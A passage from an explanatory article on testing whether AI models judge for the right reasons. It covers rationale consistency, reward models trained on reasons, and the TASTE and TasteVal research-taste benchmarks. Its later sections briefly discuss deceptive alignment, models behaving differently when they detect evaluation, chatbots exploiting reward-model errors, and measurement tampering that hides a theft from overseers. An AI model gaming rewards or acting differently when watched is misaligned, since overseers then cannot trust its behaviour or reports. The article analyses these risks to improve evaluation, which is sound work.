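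They started from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people explained their preferences in free text. GPT-5 split each explanation into separate reasons, dropping general remarks and repetition, and the team kept comparisons with three to seven reasons. The model under test lists its own reasons, normally five, before choosing an answer. Another language model gives each pair of human reason i and model reason j a score s_ij between 0 and 1, where 1 means the two reasons make the same point based on the same evidence.

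A vague reason such as "B follows the instructions better" could match several human reasons at once, so each reason may appear in only one pair. The program picks the set of pairs π with the highest total:

S = max over π of Σ s_ij, where the sum covers the pairs (i, j) in π

rationale consistency = average over all comparisons of S / (number of human reasons)

Suppose a person and the model each gave two reasons. The model's first reason scores 0.9 against the person's first and 0.8 against the person's second, while its second reason scores 0.7 and 0. Pairing the two first reasons uses the highest single score, but the total is only 0.9 + 0 = 0.9. Swapping the pairs gives 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5, so the comparison scores 1.5 / 2 = 0.75.

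The measure can distinguish between models that make the same choice for different reasons. In one comparison, a user asked for advertisements for something called "Tips", with a limit of 100 characters and the message that playing a game in advance relieves stress. The person preferred response B and gave four reasons: response A left out the name, used hashtags and was too long, while B did not mention playing in advance. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, also chose B. The larger model, o3, matched three of the four reasons, since it checked the lengths and identified the missing name and the missing message. The smaller model, o3-mini, matched none of them and instead favoured B for its emoji, its labelled options and a heading stating that the advertisements were under 100 characters.

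Both models were right, so accuracy alone does not distinguish them. But o3-mini had relied on the length stated in B's heading, which is a small version of trusting the camera in the vault. It could therefore have chosen an overlong response with the same heading.

Wang and colleagues tested 19 models. Accuracy and rationale consistency generally rose together, but some models with similar accuracy differed widely in consistency. The consistency score for o3-mini was almost 50% lower than for o3, and Gemini 3 Flash scored well below Gemini 3 Pro. The best models scored only about 0.4.

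That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often a second person would give the same reasons as the first. The procedure also lowers it somewhat, since a model that lists five reasons can match at most five of a person's seven. The rankings are more trustworthy than the figure itself. They were similar on a separate set of 207 creative-writing comparisons with different annotators, and replacing the language model that matched the reasons barely changed the scores.

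Wang and colleagues use "deceptive alignment" to mean giving the right label for the wrong reasons. Most researchers use the term only for a model that behaves well in training so that it can pursue a different goal later. In the slogan example, o3-mini used a shortcut, and there is no sign that it was hiding a goal.

### Training on reasons and outcomes together

The same team then used the matching to train reward models that write out their reasons. The reward multiplies two parts:

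reward = (score for the reasons) × (1 if the choice is right, 0 if it is wrong)

The score for the reasons is higher when more of the model's reasons match the human ones and when the matches come earlier in its list. For each matching reason, the program calculates the share of reasons up to and including that one that match. It adds these shares and divides the total by the number of human reasons. If a person gave four reasons and the model's first and third match, the score is (1 + 2/3) / 4 = 0.42. If its first and second match, the score is (1 + 1) / 4 = 0.5.

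A model with 30 billion parameters averaged 84.6% accuracy on two benchmarks when trained with the combined reward, compared with 80.3% when rewarded for choices alone. When each version served as the reward model for a chatbot, the chatbot scored 69.1% on creative writing with the version trained on the combined reward and 62.0% with the other version.

The effect on the reasons themselves was more mixed.

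| Training | Rationale consistency, same kind of data | Rationale consistency, creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Rewards for choices | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Rewards for reasons and choices | 0.37 | 0.25 |

When only its choices were rewarded, the model learned to choose correctly but gave worse reasons. The share of its reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. The combined reward brought this share close to zero, but its improvement over the starting model shrank from 12 percentage points on familiar data to 1.4 on creative writing. In that unfamiliar domain, the main benefit of the combined reward was preventing damage that rewarding choices alone would have done.

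Wang and colleagues also tried rewarding the reasons alone, and the model made choices that contradicted its reasons. Matching people's reasons may therefore be unreliable as a test as well as a training reward, because a model can learn to list the reasons people give while something else determines its choice. A high score is more convincing if the model's choices also change when the developer changes the feature the model cites.

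### Choosing between research proposals

Judging research is an unfamiliar domain that matters now, because developers already use AI to do research and would like it to choose what to work on. There is no quick way to check whether a proposal is good. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models prefer the same AI safety proposals as experienced researchers.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals to answer 45 questions, such as what research would help when defences score well on benchmarks but then fail against new attacks. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety took part, and four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5. They first scored the proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

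Before discussion, the researchers' preferences agreed only 53% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. After discussion, they agreed 49% of the time overall, but 68% of the time for revised judgements in which a researcher reported strong confidence. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs, which left 92 pairs in total.

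Baig and colleagues estimated human performance by comparing each label with scores from researchers who hadn't discussed the proposals with the person who gave the label. These scores agreed with the label 77% of the time. The scores for the two proposals in a pair often came from different people, who may use the scale differently. On the 50 pairs where one of these researchers had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

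The filtering is reasonable, but it limits TASTE to the minority of the original comparisons on which experts share a judgement. On the rest, there was little agreement for a model to match. Transcripts of the discussions help explain why. In 17% of disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. Fuller information would settle many of these. Another 23% came from different expectations about what would work, and 21% from disagreement about how much importance, tractability and novelty should count. When researchers weigh these criteria differently, a developer has to decide whose view to use.

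The 19 models scored between about 41% and 60%, with Claude Fable 5 at the top. The margin of error, about ten percentage points either way, is too large to rank most of the models. The gap between Fable 5 and the researchers is probably real, though. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance even though they are among the strongest models on general tests of agents, so doing well on those tests doesn't guarantee this kind of judgement.

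A model that scores near chance can still be following a consistent rule. Fable 5 chose correctly on 60% of pairs overall and on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If both figures come from the same setup, it got only about four of the other 18 pairs right, far fewer than it would by guessing. In those 18 pairs, both proposals answered the same question, and models tended to prefer the one that answered it more directly, although both the models and the researchers had been told not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, the models' accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 percentage points.

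Showing the models a few examples of the researchers' preferences improved some models but not others. The models' written justifications suggested that they often looked for simple patterns to use as shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked.

One reader of the *TASTE* announcement objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough time. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and the models wrote little and couldn't search the web. This is a fair criticism of TASTE as a test of considered judgement, since for now it measures how well models predict experts' fairly quick opinions. Fable 5's score rose with more thinking, from 48% at its lowest effort setting to 60% at its highest, and the researchers might also have changed their minds after a day of reading the literature.

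### When matching experts is the wrong test

A model could disagree with researchers because its judgement is better than theirs, and tests that score results instead of agreement can detect this. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models a fixed research problem and had them design a series of experiments, which a separate coding agent ran. It measured how much compute a model needed to match an expert's result. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

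Designing experiments for a given problem is a different skill from recognising which problem deserves the work, so this doesn't contradict the TASTE result. Two other studies from November 2026 found a similar division. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) reports that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave models the literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but did much worse on concrete approaches.

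The right test depends on the developer's target. A model meant to stand in for a panel of reviewers needs to match their judgements, including their preferences about novelty. If the developer wants to identify research that will succeed, they should test the model against research results rather than reviewers' opinions, wherever the results arrive soon enough. Safety research often concerns systems that don't exist yet, so for many proposals expert opinion is the only evidence available. A model that disagrees with the experts could then be either wrong or more accurate than they are.

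### Cases that no human can label

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and urged designers to set out what a benchmark can't measure as well as what it can. A test of human judgement has several large gaps in what it can measure.

Test results are limited by the range of settings tested. If a model passes a test at three new hospitals, that is evidence about a fourth only if the fourth is similar. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) makes the same general point about its own alignment tests, and adds that readers should consider a lack of observed failures alongside evidence that the model can tell when it is being evaluated. If a model behaves differently in a test, the result may not hold outside it.

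Tests can also miss errors in reward models. A test covers only a sample of cases, but a chatbot in training keeps producing whatever earns a high score, so it can find rare responses that the reward model misjudges even if the test contained none of them. Clymer and colleagues note that a reward model used this way has to generalise well in the worst case, whereas their benchmark measures average performance.

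The hardest case to test is the last row of the vault table, where people can't work out that the diamond is gone. Collecting new human labels doesn't help because they would be wrong too, and a direct translator's correct answers would be marked as errors.

A developer can build tests that imitate such cases. In the measurement-tampering benchmark, the designers wrote the test so that they knew whether the diamond was there, whatever the measurements showed. A similar test could give labellers only the camera footage while the developer keeps the sensor logs. If the model reports a theft that the labellers would miss, it isn't simply predicting their answers from the footage.

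A model that passes this test might still be predicting what a better-informed person would say. For example, it could pass by simulating the developer, who has the logs. Making the stand-in cases harder doesn't solve this, because someone must still know the right answers to mark the test, and the model could be predicting what that more capable person would say. For decisions that nobody can check, the developer has to argue that they resemble the stand-in cases, look for evidence inside the model about what it represents, or keep the model from making them.
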